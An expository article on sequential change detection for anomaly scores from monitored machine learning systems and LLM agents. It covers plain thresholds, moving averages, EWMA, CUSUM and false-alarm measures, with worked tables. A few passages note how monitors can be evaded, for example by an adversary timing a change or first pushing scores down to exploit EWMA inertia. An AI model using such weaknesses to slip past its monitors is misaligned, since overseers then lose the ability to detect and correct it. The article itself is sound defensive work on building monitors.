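# Sequential change detection for anomaly scores in monitoring machine learning systems

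## What does a monitor see, and how is its success measured?

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with noticing, as data arrive, that the process producing them has changed. It began in factory quality control. Walter Shewhart plotted measurements on a chart and raised an alarm at the first one outside fixed limits. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from past and current measurements. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) lists some later uses, including detecting machine failures, network intrusions and the onset of an epidemic.

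A deployed machine learning system poses the same problem. Its users change, the documents it draws on change, and its developers update it. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that, for a language model in service, whether the system's behaviour has changed matters more than whether one answer is good. An alarm may lead to recalibration, a human review or the suspension of a feature, so false alarms cause needless work and disruption, and after enough of them staff will learn to ignore the monitor. Late alarms are harmful too, because they delay the response to a real change. Most of the theory concerns how much longer detection must take to make false alarms rarer by a given amount.

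### From behaviour to a stream of scores

At each step, a monitor produces an anomaly score, a number that tends to be larger when the monitored system behaves unusually. A step can be one prediction, one user request, or one action by an agent (a language model that works through a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine).

Prediction error is perhaps the most familiar source of such scores. If a model usually forecasts the next reading well, a large error suggests that something is different. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applies the idea to agents. Each step yields a list of at least 43 numbers that describe the text the agent wrote, how uncertain it was about its words, and which action it took. A small network forecasts the next list, and the score comes from the largest squared forecast error, after dividing each error by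 its usual size in healthy runs.

Anomaly scores can also come from an input's distance from familiar data, which requires no forecast. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new point lies from the centre of the familiar data, scaled by the data's spread and adjusted for correlations. Dubey uses it as a less compute-intensive alternative to the forecasting network.

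For agents, a monitor can also use a suspicion score for each step. A second language model can rate every step, although by Dubey's account this costs more than running the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead trains a model on successful runs only to reconstruct the internal representation of each step, and uses the squared reconstruction error as the score. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) also compares each step with a reference from successful runs, and it points out that when an agent leaves something out, the run still consists of ordinary text and ordinary tool calls. The score may therefore not respond to the failure, and averaging or accumulating it afterward cannot fix that.

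The baseline is the distribution of scores while nothing is wrong. Someone has to estimate it from a healthy period, and the estimate is specific to one system in one setting. Dubey fitted a monitor to agents running on one language model (Qwen 2.5), then applied it to agents running on another (Llama 3.1) with matched tasks and tools. It raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Even within one system, a baseline estimated from little data is imprecise. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2022) compares nine variants of a control chart in a toy example with a reference set of 100. The intended false-alarm rate was 5% of points, but the actual rates on new healthy data ranged from 0% to 10%.

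The change-point is the unknown step at which the distribution of the scores departs from the baseline. A change may be persistent, as when an update permanently alters a model, or temporary, ending by itself after a limited number of steps. Temporary changes include a burst of hostile requests, or a corrupted document that an agent reads and then moves on from. The scores then return to the baseline, and if the detection rule has not yet raised an alarm, these later scores count as evidence against a change.

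A live alarm can use only the scores that have already arrived. Statisticians call the alarm time of such a causal rule a stopping time, meaning that whether the alarm comes at step 20 depends only on scores 1 to 20. Analysis after the fact can also use later scores. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, standardises each score by the mean and standard deviation of the entire run, so the value at step 3 depends on what happens at step 30. One method in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* picks out the few highest scores. Both approaches are sensible for finding the step that ruined a finished run, but good results with such scores are no evidence that an alarm would have come in time. Dubey's monitor is causal throughout. It alarms at the first step at which the running statistic exceeds a threshold, which Dubey derived from healthy runs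 set aside for the purpose.

### A running example, and the plain threshold

In an example simple enough to calculate by hand, the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Their mean is 0 under the baseline and moves to δ at the change-point, so δ is the size of the shift in baseline standard deviations. Real scores rarely fit this model, partly because an agent's steps depend on one another, but the example shows most of what matters. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023) use the same model with δ = 1 for their simulations in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, and note that it fits the real task of finding faint streaks of space objects in telescope images.

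The simplest rule, called a plain threshold or Shewhart rule, raises an alarm at the first score above a fixed limit, such as 3. Each decision depends only on the current score. Under the baseline, a standard normal score exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so the wait for the first alarm follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/0.00135, or about 741 steps. After a change that raises the mean score by δ, the mean wait is 1 divided by the probability that a standard normal score exceeds 3 − δ.

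| Shift size δ | Chance of an alarm at each step | Mean wait (steps) | Chance of an alarm within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.00135 | 741 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.00187 | 536 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.0062 | 161 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 44 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.999 |

Many textbook charts alarm both above 3 and below −3, which doubles the false-alarm chance to 0.0027 and halves the mean wait to about 370 steps. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) converts that wait into factory time, where 30 sample means an hour gives one false alarm in about 12.3 hours of production. The same conversion is useful for any monitor. For example, a service that scores ten requests a second gets through the one-sided chart's mean wait of 741 steps in 74 seconds.

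For a shift of 3, the plain threshold is hard to improve on because a wait of two steps leaves little to save. A shift of 1 leaves much more room for improvement. The sum of the first 44 changed scores has a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of √44, or about 6.6, so its mean is more than six standard deviations above the sum's baseline mean. The evidence for a change is overwhelming well before the 44th score, but the plain threshold doesn't accumulate it because it tests each score separately.

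The rule hardly works at all for still smaller shifts. At δ = 0.1, the mean wait is 536 steps for a true alarm and 741 for a false one, so an alarm gives the operator almost no information about whether a change has occurred. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a stream of this kind in which the change occurs at step 500 but is not visible. A rule that accumulates evidence over all past scores detects it at around step 1,000. This is one simulated stream, not an average, and the rule's false-alarm rate differs from the plain threshold's, but it shows that the scores contain information that a rule with memory can use. Memory also has drawbacks, the most obvious being that smoothing the scores delays the response to a large shift.

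### Measuring delay

The detection delay is the number of steps from the change-point to the alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee count an alarm on the first changed score as a delay of zero, while Gary Lorden, whose 1971 paper founded much of this theory, counted it as a delay of one. The waits in the table follow Lorden's convention. The one-step difference is negligible in a wait of 44 steps but is half of a wait of 2.

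T is the step of the alarm, and ν is the change-point, the first step with a changed score. The conditional delay is the expected value of T − ν + 1, given that no alarm came before ν. This condition excludes alarms before the change, which are false alarms and would otherwise count as very fast detections.

For most rules this delay depends on when the change happens, and no rule is best for every change-point. For example, if the change happens at step 500, no rule does better than one that always alarms at step 500. One approach, which Albert Shiryaev took in the early theory, is to treat the change-point as random with a known distribution and average over it. Operators of machine learning systems seldom know such a distribution. The alternative is to judge each rule by its worst case, which has two standard versions.

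- Moshe Pollak's criterion takes the conditional delay at the worst change-point, and averages over the scores that came before the change.
- Lorden's criterion takes the worst change-point and also the worst possible past, that is, the sequence of earlier scores that leaves the rule least ready to respond.

Pollak's and Lorden's criteria give the same value for the plain threshold, 44 steps for δ = 1, because the rule ignores past scores and so it doesn't matter when the change comes or what preceded it. The criteria can differ when a rule uses past scores. Suppose a rule alarms when the average of the last ten scores exceeds some limit, and the scores just before the change happened to be extremely low. Those scores hold the average down until they leave the window, so the rule can't alarm on any of the first nine changed scores. Pollak's criterion weights such a past by its small probability,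 while Lorden's gives it full weight.

Lorden's figure is therefore always at least as large as the other. Whether an alarm has come before step ν depends only on the scores before ν, so the delay given no earlier alarm is an average over possible pasts, and an average cannot exceed the worst case. Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's measure somewhat pessimistic, which seems right for accidental faults. The measure is more reasonable when someone trying to avoid detection can watch the scores and choose when to begin.

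Average delay can also be the wrong measure. Sokolov and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, a change ends by itself but is still worth detecting afterwards, as with water contamination, and the mean delay may be adequate. In the second, such as an attack, a detection after the deadline counts as a miss. In the third, the change lasts a long time but the decision has to come early, as when a radar operator must confirm a new target within a few scans. For the last two, the natural measure is the probability of detection before a deadline, which is the chance that the alarm comes within k steps of the change-point, given no earlier alarm, at the least favourable change-point.

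For a temporary change, k is normally the duration of the change, which is usually unknown. Taking the worst case over durations as well would be useless, because the comparison would then depend only on single-step changes, which are always the hardest to detect. Sokolov and colleagues therefore average the detection probability over a range of plausible durations. In the running example with δ = 1 and durations of 5 to 10 steps, all equally likely, the plain threshold at 3 detects about 16% of the changes in time. This rate is hard to infer from the threshold's mean delay of 44 steps, which is compatible with a fair number of early alarms and also with missing five changes out of six.

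### Measuring false alarms

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length (ARL), the expected number of steps before a false alarm when nothing has changed. It is used instead of the probability of a false alarm because, in an endless stream, the plain threshold will eventually raise one with probability 1 even if nothing ever changes. Some authors call the ARL the mean time to false alarm and quote its reciprocal as the false-alarm rate. For the plain threshold at 3, the ARL is 741.

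The figure of 741 assumes independent scores. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, give lower bounds on the ARL without that assumption. Let α be the largest chance of a false alarm at any single step. If this limit holds at every step whatever the earlier scores were, the ARL is at least 1/α. If the scores may depend on one another in any way, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the first m steps is still at most mα, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Adding up the resulting lower bounds on the chance of reaching each step without an alarm gives an ARL of at least (1 + 1/α)/2, which is 371 steps in the example. Dependence between the scores can therefore reduce the guaranteed ARL by up to about half, provided that the single-step chance is right.

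False alarms can be common well before the ARL has elapsed. With a geometric run length, the chance of one by then is about 63%, and for the plain threshold at 3 the median wait is only 513 steps. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes an alarm on the blood tests of heart-attack patients that had an ARL of 180 measurements. The run length was roughly exponential (the continuous counterpart of geometric), so a patient with 60 measurements whose potassium level never changed would still face a 28% chance of a false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% required an ARL of about 1,200.

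The local false-alarm probability is close to what the physician wants to know in that case. If no alarm has come by step ℓ, there is some chance of a false alarm within the next m steps, where m might span a working day or a typical task. The local false-alarm probability is the largest value of this chance over all ℓ. The plain threshold has no memory, so its chance is the same at every step and equals 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the false-alarm probability of a single step. At a threshold of 3, this is 1.3% over 10 steps, 13% over 100 and 74% over 1,000.

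The condition "no alarm yet" matters because someone watching a monitor that has been quiet for 5,000 steps needs to know the chance of a false alarm given that silence. The unconditional chance, judged at the outset, that the first false alarm falls between step ℓ and step ℓ + m is of no use to them. For the plain threshold, this chance shrinks towards zero as ℓ grows, only because a false alarm has most likely happened already. Sokolov and colleagues therefore prefer the conditional version, and prove that it is also the stricter of the two.

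When the run length is exactly geometric, the ARL and the local false-alarm probability determine each other. Keeping that probability at α over m steps requires an ARL of 1/(1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)). This relation nearly holds for several standard rules with memory once their ARL is large, which is why the ARL has long worked well as a measure. But a large ARL does not in general guarantee a low local false-alarm probability. Sokolov and colleagues prove this with a contrived rule that never alarms for a long fixed time, then alarms at random with a high probability at each step. If the silent period lasts 10,000 steps and the alarm probability is then one half per step, the ARL is 10,002, but the probability of a false alarm within the ten steps after the silent period is 99.9%.

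A poorly estimated baseline can raise a monitor's average run length (ARL) without reducing the risk of early false alarms. If the healthy sample overstates the normal spread of the scores, the limits are too wide and the monitor may almost never raise an alarm. If the sample understates the spread, false alarms start at once. The very long runs in the first case pull up the average, but the early alarms in the second case still occur. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) gives figures for a chart that tracks variance, with limits set so that the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 steps is 25%. The ARL is about 3,450 with a known baseline and about 6,800 with an estimated one, even though the risk over the first 1,000 steps is the same.

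The ARL is also awkward for short runs because an agent that finishes its task in 50 steps cannot have a false alarm at step 741. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) uses a truncated ARL for production runs of a fixed length I, counting a run without any alarm as if the alarm had come at step I + 1. A common target is a truncated ARL of I, which for a plain threshold and 50-step runs means a false alarm in about 4% of healthy runs. Dubey sets the threshold more directly, so that a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, exceeds it at some point. For tasks with a clear beginning and end, this is easier to explain to whoever has to answer the alarms. It requires no assumption about the shape of the run-length distribution, only enough healthy runs to estimate a small percentage.

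In the other direction there is a guarantee. Sokolov and colleagues prove that a rule whose local false-alarm probability over m steps is at most α must have an ARL of at least

1 + m(1 − α)/α.

The ARL is the sum, over every step, of the probability that no alarm has come by then. These steps fall into m groups according to their position within successive blocks of m steps. From any step reached without an alarm, the rule raises no alarm in the next k blocks with probability at least (1 − α)^k, because it gets through each block with probability at least 1 − α. Summed over all k from zero upwards, these probabilities come to at least 1/α, so each group contributes at least 1/α times the probability of reaching its first step without an alarm. That probability is 1 for the first group and at least 1 − α for each of the other m − 1, so the total over all groups is at least α + m(1 − α). Dividing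 this by α gives the bound.

With m = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the bound is 19,001 steps. This is nearly exact for the plain threshold, which needs an ARL of 19,496 steps by the geometric formula. To be 95% sure of 1,000 steps without a false alarm, one therefore needs an ARL more than nineteen times that length, and the threshold in the running example has to rise from 3 to about 3.88. The mean wait to detect a shift of 3 then rises from 2 steps to about 5, which most operators could accept. For a shift of 1, it rises from 44 steps to about 500.

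## What do averaging and exponential smoothing do to a monitored score?

A plain threshold is slow to detect small shifts, so people usually average recent scores and set a threshold on the average. Averaging partly cancels the noise in individual scores but keeps a shift that affects all of them.

The simplest version is the moving average, the sum of the last w scores divided by w. In the running example, the scores are independent with variance 1, so their sum has variance w. Dividing the sum by w divides its variance by w², so the average has variance 1/w and standard deviation 1/√w. With w = 25, the standard deviation is 0.2, so a shift of 1 eventually moves the average by five standard deviations.

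The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, has no sharp edge to its window. It starts at the baseline mean, here 0, and each new score X updates it by the rule

new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λX,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The newest score has weight λ, the one before it λ(1 − λ), the one before that λ(1 − λ)², and so on. A small λ means heavy smoothing, and λ = 1 gives back the plain threshold. For independent scores the variance of the average is the sum of the squared weights. This is a geometric series with first term λ² and ratio (1 − λ)², so it adds up to λ²/(1 − (1 − λ)²), which simplifies to λ/(2 − λ).

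A moving average of w scores suppresses noise as well as an EWMA when 1/w = λ/(2 − λ), so the EWMA's equivalent window is (2 − λ)/λ. This is 9 scores for λ = 0.2 and 39 for λ = 0.05. The two averages still weight individual scores differently. With λ = 0.05, the newest score gets about twice the weight it would in a 39-score moving average, and scores older than 39 steps keep about 14% of the total weight. The EWMA also uses less memory, because it stores only its last value, while a moving average stores the last w scores.

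### The cost in delay

Both rules raise an alarm when the average exceeds L times its own baseline standard deviation. The limit is L/√w for the moving average and L√(λ/(2 − λ)) for the EWMA. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) also uses this one-sided form of the EWMA limit.

A rough delay follows from the mean response alone, that is, from replacing every score by its expected value. After k changed scores, a moving average contains k scores with mean δ and w − k scores with mean 0, so its mean is kδ/w. This reaches L/√w when

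k = L√w/δ.

The window can hold at most w changed scores, so the formula applies only if L√w/δ is at most w, that is, if w is at least (L/δ)². For L = 3 and δ = 1, windows of 9, 25 and 100 scores give delays of 9, 15 and 30 steps, and quadrupling the window doubles the delay. Windows shorter than 9 leave so much noise in the average that the limit is higher than the mean can reach. With w = 4, the limit is 1.5, but the mean of the average never rises above 1.

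For δ = 3 the same windows take 3, 5 and 10 steps, although a single changed score already has a mean equal to the plain threshold. For δ = 0.1 the shortest usable window is 900 scores. A window long enough to detect faint shifts is therefore slow to detect large ones.

The mean of an EWMA closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap at each step. After k changed scores it is δ(1 − (1 − λ)^k), and it crosses the limit when

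k = ln(1 − L√(λ/(2 − λ))/δ) / ln(1 − λ).

With L = 3 and λ = 0.05, the limit is 0.48. The formula gives 12.8 for δ = 1 and 3.4 for δ = 3, so the average crosses the limit on the 13th and 4th changed scores, respectively. With λ = 0.2, the limit is 1. At δ = 3 the average crosses it on the 2nd changed score, but at δ = 1 its mean approaches 1 without reaching it.

Setting λ = 0.2 can still detect a shift of 1, because noise, which this calculation ignores, can push the average over the limit. Once the average has settled around its new mean of 1, it has a standard deviation of a third and is above the limit about half the time. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, computed the true delays by dividing the range between the limits into small intervals and tracking the probabilities of moving between them. For λ = 0.2 and δ = 1, they found a mean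 delay of 10.5 steps.

The calculation also holds L fixed, which makes the comparison between windows unfair. Successive averages share most of their scores, so a heavily smoothed average changes slowly and, at the same L, crosses the limit by chance less often, which gives it a longer ARL. To keep the ARL constant, L must decrease as smoothing increases. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control that is New, Nonparametric, Simple* (2019) gives a limit of 0.620 for λ = 0.1 and an ARL of 370, which corresponds to an L of about 2.7.

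Lucas and Saccucci adjust L for each λ so that every chart has an ARL of 500. Their charts alarm on both upward and downward changes, and the delays below assume the change is present from the first step.

| λ | Equivalent window | L | Delay, δ = 0.5 | Delay, δ = 1 | Delay, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain threshold) | 1 | 3.090 | 201 | 54.6 | 2.15 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 2.962 | 41.8 | 10.5 | 2.38 |
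| 0.1 | 19 | 2.814 | 31.3 | 10.3 | 2.87 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 2.615 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 3.50 |
| 0.03 | 66 | 2.437 | 29.3 | 12.6 | 4.03 |

With L lowered to 2.615, the mean-response formula gives 11 steps for λ = 0.05 and δ = 1, close to the true 11.4. The table also shows that the choice of λ has little effect on the delay for a medium shift. Between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.03, the equivalent window grows sevenfold, but the delay at δ = 1 changes by little more than two steps. At δ = 3, going from no smoothing to λ = 0.03 nearly doubles the delay, but adds only two steps.

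Smoothing helps more when false alarms must be rarer. Lucas and Saccucci list the best λ for each combination of shift and ARL. For a shift of 1, raising the ARL from 500 to 5,000 lengthens the shortest achievable delay from 10.2 to 15.2 steps. With a plain two-sided threshold, the same increase lengthens it from 55 to about 305 steps.

*A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (Knoth, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) uses simulation to find the moving-average window with the shortest delay at an ARL of 370. The mean-response calculation predicts that the best window is the shortest usable one, (L/δ)². With L = 3, the formula gives 9 scores for δ = 1, which matches the simulations. For shifts of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, it gives 25, 56 and 225, but the simulated optima were 20, 35 and 76. The formula overestimates the best window for small shifts because L should be lower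 for long windows, and because noise often pushes the average over the limit before its mean gets there.

### Inertia

So far we have assumed that the average is exactly 0 when the change occurs. In a running monitor, it is usually somewhat above or below 0. If it is below, the changed scores must first bring it back up to 0, which delays detection. The quality-control literature calls this effect inertia.

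For the EWMA with λ = 0.05 and L = 3, one standard deviation of the average is 0.16. The average is at least that far below its mean about one time in six. After a shift of 1, the expected value of the average reaches the control limit in 13 steps if the average starts at its mean, 16 if it starts 0.16 below, and 19 if it starts 0.32 below. Averages that start above the mean reach the limit sooner, so inertia has only a weak effect on the delay averaged over all pasts. It matters more under Lorden's criterion, which uses the worst past.

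*The Inertial Properties of Quality Control Charts* (Woodall and Mahmoud, 2005) measures inertia by signal resistance, the largest deviation from target that does not cause an immediate alarm. By the EWMA update rule, if the average is z and the limit is h, the next score must exceed (h − (1 − λ)z)/λ to raise an immediate alarm. With λ = 0.05, this threshold is 9.6 standard deviations when the average is 0 and 15.7 when the average is two of its own standard deviations below 0. With λ = 0.2, the thresholds are 5 and 7.7. A heavily smoothed monitor can therefore miss a single score of 9, which any operator would want to catch.

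If a chart also alarms on the low side, the run ends when the average falls below the lower limit. This limits the resistance to L√((2 − λ)/λ), which is L times the square root of the equivalent window, or 18.7 standard deviations for λ = 0.05. A monitor that alarms only on high scores has no such limit, because its average can keep drifting down. CUSUM, the main alternative to averaging, avoids this drift by resetting to zero.

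Researchers disagree about how much this inertia matters in practice. Lucas and Saccucci computed the delay for a chart with λ = 0.133 when the average is at one limit and the scores shift toward the other. The delay rises from 9.8 to 13.3 steps at δ = 1 and from 2.6 to 4.2 at δ = 3. They call this situation highly unlikely. Ghasemian and Noorossana (2024), in a survey of EWMA inertia, describe it as a major concern to engineers and statisticians. Lucas and Saccucci's view seems right for accidental changes in independent scores, since chance seldom puts the average near its lower limit. It is less reassuring if someone can deliberately push the scores down before causing trouble.

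As a remedy, Woodall and Mahmoud support keeping a limit on single scores alongside the limit on the average, especially when λ is small. Lucas and Saccucci suggest setting this extra limit at 4.0 to 4.5 standard deviations for a chart with an ARL of 500, which is high enough to add few false alarms.

The extra limit reduces the protection that smoothing offers against isolated extreme scores. Lucas and Saccucci tested this with a baseline in which up to 10% of the scores had three times the standard deviation of the rest, while the overall standard deviation stayed the same. As the share of such scores grew, the run lengths fell substantially with little or no smoothing but tended to rise with heavy smoothing. They advise against the combined rule where healthy scores are known to include occasional outliers. They also examined a different rule that leaves a single extreme score out of the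 average and raises an alarm if two come in a row.

### Delay from a fresh start

Many published comparisons of smoothing rules measure detection delay only for changes already present when monitoring begins. This can make heavy smoothing look much better than it is.

While the window of a moving average with w = 100 is filling, the average covers only the n scores that have arrived, and many designs use the exact limit L/√n. If the change is present from the start, every score in the average is a changed one, so the mean of the average is δ immediately. It reaches the limit when n = (L/δ)², which is 9 steps for L = 3 and δ = 1. If the change comes after 100 healthy scores, the same rule takes 30 steps, because the healthy scores dilute the changed ones. A longer window does not slow detection when the delay is measured from a fresh start. Knoth and colleagues recount that Wong, Gan and Chang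 found in 2004 that, on this measure, the moving average with the longest window was the quickest for any shift. The measure therefore cannot be used to choose the best window.

The same happens with the EWMA if its limit follows the exact variance, which after n steps is λ/(2 − λ) times 1 − (1 − λ)^(2n). At an ARL of 200, Knoth and colleagues give a fresh-start delay of 5.7 steps for λ = 0.05 and δ = 1. Reducing λ to 0.007, equivalent to a window of about 285 scores, shortens the delay to 3.8 steps. For large shifts that come later, reducing λ lengthens the delay instead. With λ = 0.05 and a shift of 2.24, the delay is 1.7 steps from a fresh start and 4.0 for a change at step 100.

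A constant limit removes most of this advantage. Lucas and Saccucci used the long-run limit throughout, and for λ = 0.05 and δ = 1 their delay is 11.4 steps from a fresh start and 11.2 in a long-running monitor. A constant limit also slows the response at start-up, because it is too wide for an average that has not yet reached its full spread. After 10 steps with λ = 0.05, the standard deviation of the average is 80% of its long-run value. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* finds that this start-up term cannot be neglected in very short runs.

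The delay from a fresh start therefore matters for a task of a few dozen steps. Lucas and Saccucci propose a head start, which sets the initial average partway to the limit. Starting halfway cuts the delay for λ = 0.05 and δ = 1 from 11.4 to 6.9 steps, but it also lowers the ARL from 500 to 434. A head start helps only with faults that are present from the first step or soon after.

The conditional delay for a late change-point is more useful for a monitor that runs continuously. For most standard charts, this delay quickly settles to a constant. *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (2018) traces the idea of measuring this steady-state delay to Roberts in 1966. It also describes a variant in which the operator restarts the chart after each false alarm and the change comes much later.

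An average over the whole history never settles in this way. After 10,000 healthy scores, it would take about 300 changed scores to cross its limit at L = 3 and δ = 1, and this number grows with the length of the healthy period. Knoth and colleagues simulated a related rule that averages the running averages. It detected changes that began after about step 30 far more slowly than an EWMA with λ = 0.05, and they conjecture that its delay grows without bound.

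### Smoothing more than once

A monitored score that still looks noisy after smoothing can be smoothed again. A double EWMA feeds the output of one EWMA into another, and a triple EWMA repeats the step. With the same λ in both rounds, a score that is j steps old has weight λ²(j + 1)(1 − λ)^j in the double version. For λ = 0.1, the newest score has weight 0.01, while a score eight or nine steps old has weight 0.039, nearly four times as much. This weighting is poorly suited to detecting a recent change.

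The case for double smoothing came from comparisons with a single EWMA that used the same λ. In one comparison, by Zhang and Chen (2005), a freshly started single EWMA with λ = 0.1 took 12.4 steps to detect a shift of 0.67, and the double version took 10.7. But the double version smooths more heavily at the same λ. Knoth and colleagues compared it with a single EWMA at λ = 0.05, which has nearly the same long-run variance and also took 10.7 steps. They then computed the delays for a change at step 100, with the ARL at 200 for every chart.

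| Shift size δ | EWMA (λ = 0.05) | Double EWMA (λ = 0.1) | Triple EWMA (λ = 0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 64.6 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| 0.67 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| 1.12 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| 2.24 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| 4.47 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

The single EWMA detects shifts of every size faster than double or triple smoothing. The difference is small for faint shifts, where any rule needs dozens of scores and the exact weights hardly matter. For the largest shift, double smoothing nearly doubles the detection delay and triple smoothing nearly triples it.

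Double moving averages have the same defect, since averaging a moving average gives the most weight to scores in the middle of the combined window. Knoth and colleagues tuned a moving average, a double moving average and an EWMA for a shift of 0.6 and then for 1.5, with an ARL of 370. The EWMA detected late changes fastest at every shift they examined, followed by the ordinary moving average.

The generally weighted moving average (GWMA) adds a parameter α to the weights of an EWMA. The newest score has weight 1 − q for a constant q, and α sets how quickly the weights fall off after that. With α = 1 the rule is an ordinary EWMA with λ = 1 − q. With α below 1 it combines a fairly heavy weight on the newest score with a long memory. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (Knoth, Woodall and Tercero-Gómez, 2021) examines the version with q = 0.75 and α = 0.5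 at an ARL of 500. An earlier study had compared this version with an EWMA with λ = 0.25, and the GWMA detected a shift of 0.25 in 129 steps, against 170 for the EWMA. An EWMA with the same long-run variance as the GWMA (λ = 0.152) took 128 steps, and it detected a shift of 1 in 8.9 steps, against 11.7 for the GWMA.

These are fresh-start delays. For late changes, the matched EWMA was still faster than the generally weighted average at shifts of 0.5 and 1, and the two were almost equal at 2. At a shift of 3, the generally weighted average was faster than all three EWMAs in the comparison, because a single large score can trigger it more easily. It gives the newest score a weight of 0.25, and its long memory allows a narrow limit, so if the average is at 0, a single score of about 3.5 standard deviations triggers it. The matched EWMA needs a score of about 5.5 standard deviations, and the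 EWMA with λ = 0.25 needs about 4.5.

Knoth and colleagues nevertheless see no justification for the more complicated rule. It has no simple update formula, so the monitor must store all past scores, and designers have to find its limits by simulation. Their conclusion is slightly stronger than their results for large shifts support, but the practical advice is sound, because adding a limit on single scores to an EWMA is a simpler way to make it more sensitive to large shifts. All of these comparisons assume independent normal scores, a known baseline and a change that persists. A disturbance that ends before the average reaches its limit is harder for every rule of this kind to detect.

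### Centred smoothing

The averages above are all causal. Plots of finished runs often use centred smoothing, where the value shown at step t averages the scores on both sides of t (from t − 12 to t + 12 for a window of 25). The curve lines up well with the events that caused it, so the lag seems to have disappeared.

A live monitor cannot use the centred average, since at step t the next 12 scores do not exist yet. Waiting for them gains nothing, because the centred value for step t equals the causal average at step t + 12 and is only plotted at a different step.

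The difference in position can mislead anyone who reads detection times off such a plot. With w = 25, L = 3 and δ = 3, the mean of a causal average crosses the limit on the 5th changed score. With centred smoothing, the same crossing appears 12 steps earlier, 8 steps before the change-point, so a monitor that was late appears to have predicted the failure. To check a recorded analysis for this error, one can delete every score after step t and recompute the smoothed value at t. If the value changes, the smoothing used future scores.

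## How do CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts decide when to alarm, and how fast can any rule be?

CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic are based on comparing the hypothesis that the scores still follow the baseline with the hypothesis that they changed at a particular step. A moving average or an EWMA instead weights each score by its age.

The comparison uses the likelihood ratio Λ, which is how many times more probable a score is after the change than under the baseline. In the running example, a score x has a probability density proportional to exp(−(x − δ)²/2) after the change and exp(−x²/2) before it. Dividing one by the other gives

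log Λ = δx − δ²/2 = δ(x − δ/2).

For δ = 1, a score of 0.5 is equally probable before and after the change, so its log-likelihood ratio is 0. A score of 2 has a log-likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it is about 4.5 times as probable after the change as before. A score of −1 is about 4.5 times as probable before the change as after.

### CUSUM

The evidence for a change at step j, rather than no change, is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from step j to the present. The scores before j have the same distribution under both hypotheses, so their likelihoods cancel. The scores from j onward are independent, so their likelihood ratios multiply and the logarithms add.

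Nobody knows j, and Page's solution amounts to trying every possible value and keeping the largest sum. This looks like a growing amount of work, but it reduces to one line. Each new score adds the same amount to the sum for every earlier change-point, so it can't alter which of them is in the lead. The only new candidate is a change at the current step, which starts from zero. So if the best sum so far is positive, the new score adds to it, and otherwise the sum starts again:

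new sum = max(0, old sum + log Λ).

The rule raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. For normal scores, every log ratio contains the factor δ, and dividing by it gives the form that most practitioners use:

S = max(0, S + x − k), with k = δ/2,

and an alarm when S reaches a limit h. The threshold in log-likelihood units is δh. Under the baseline, S tends to fall by k per step until it hits zero, and after the change it tends to rise by δ − k, which is also δ/2.

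The table shows the rule applied with k = 0.5 and h = 5 to ten invented scores. The first four are from the baseline, and the rest come after an upward shift. The last column shows the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, R.

| Step | Score x | x − 0.5 | CUSUM S | Scores in the sum | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 3.0 |
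| 4 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3 | 53.8 |
| 8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.5 | 4 | 36.7 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5 | 125 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 6 | 512 |

CUSUM alarms at step 10, on the sixth changed score. No single score comes near 3, so the plain threshold would not have alarmed. The low score at step 8 lowers the sum by only 0.4.

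One can check the recursion by adding up x − 0.5 from each possible change-point to step 10. The largest total is 5.1, from starting at step 5. Starting at step 3 gives 4.7, and starting at step 7 gives 3.8. The step after the last reset is therefore also an estimate of when the change happened, and here it is correctly step 5.

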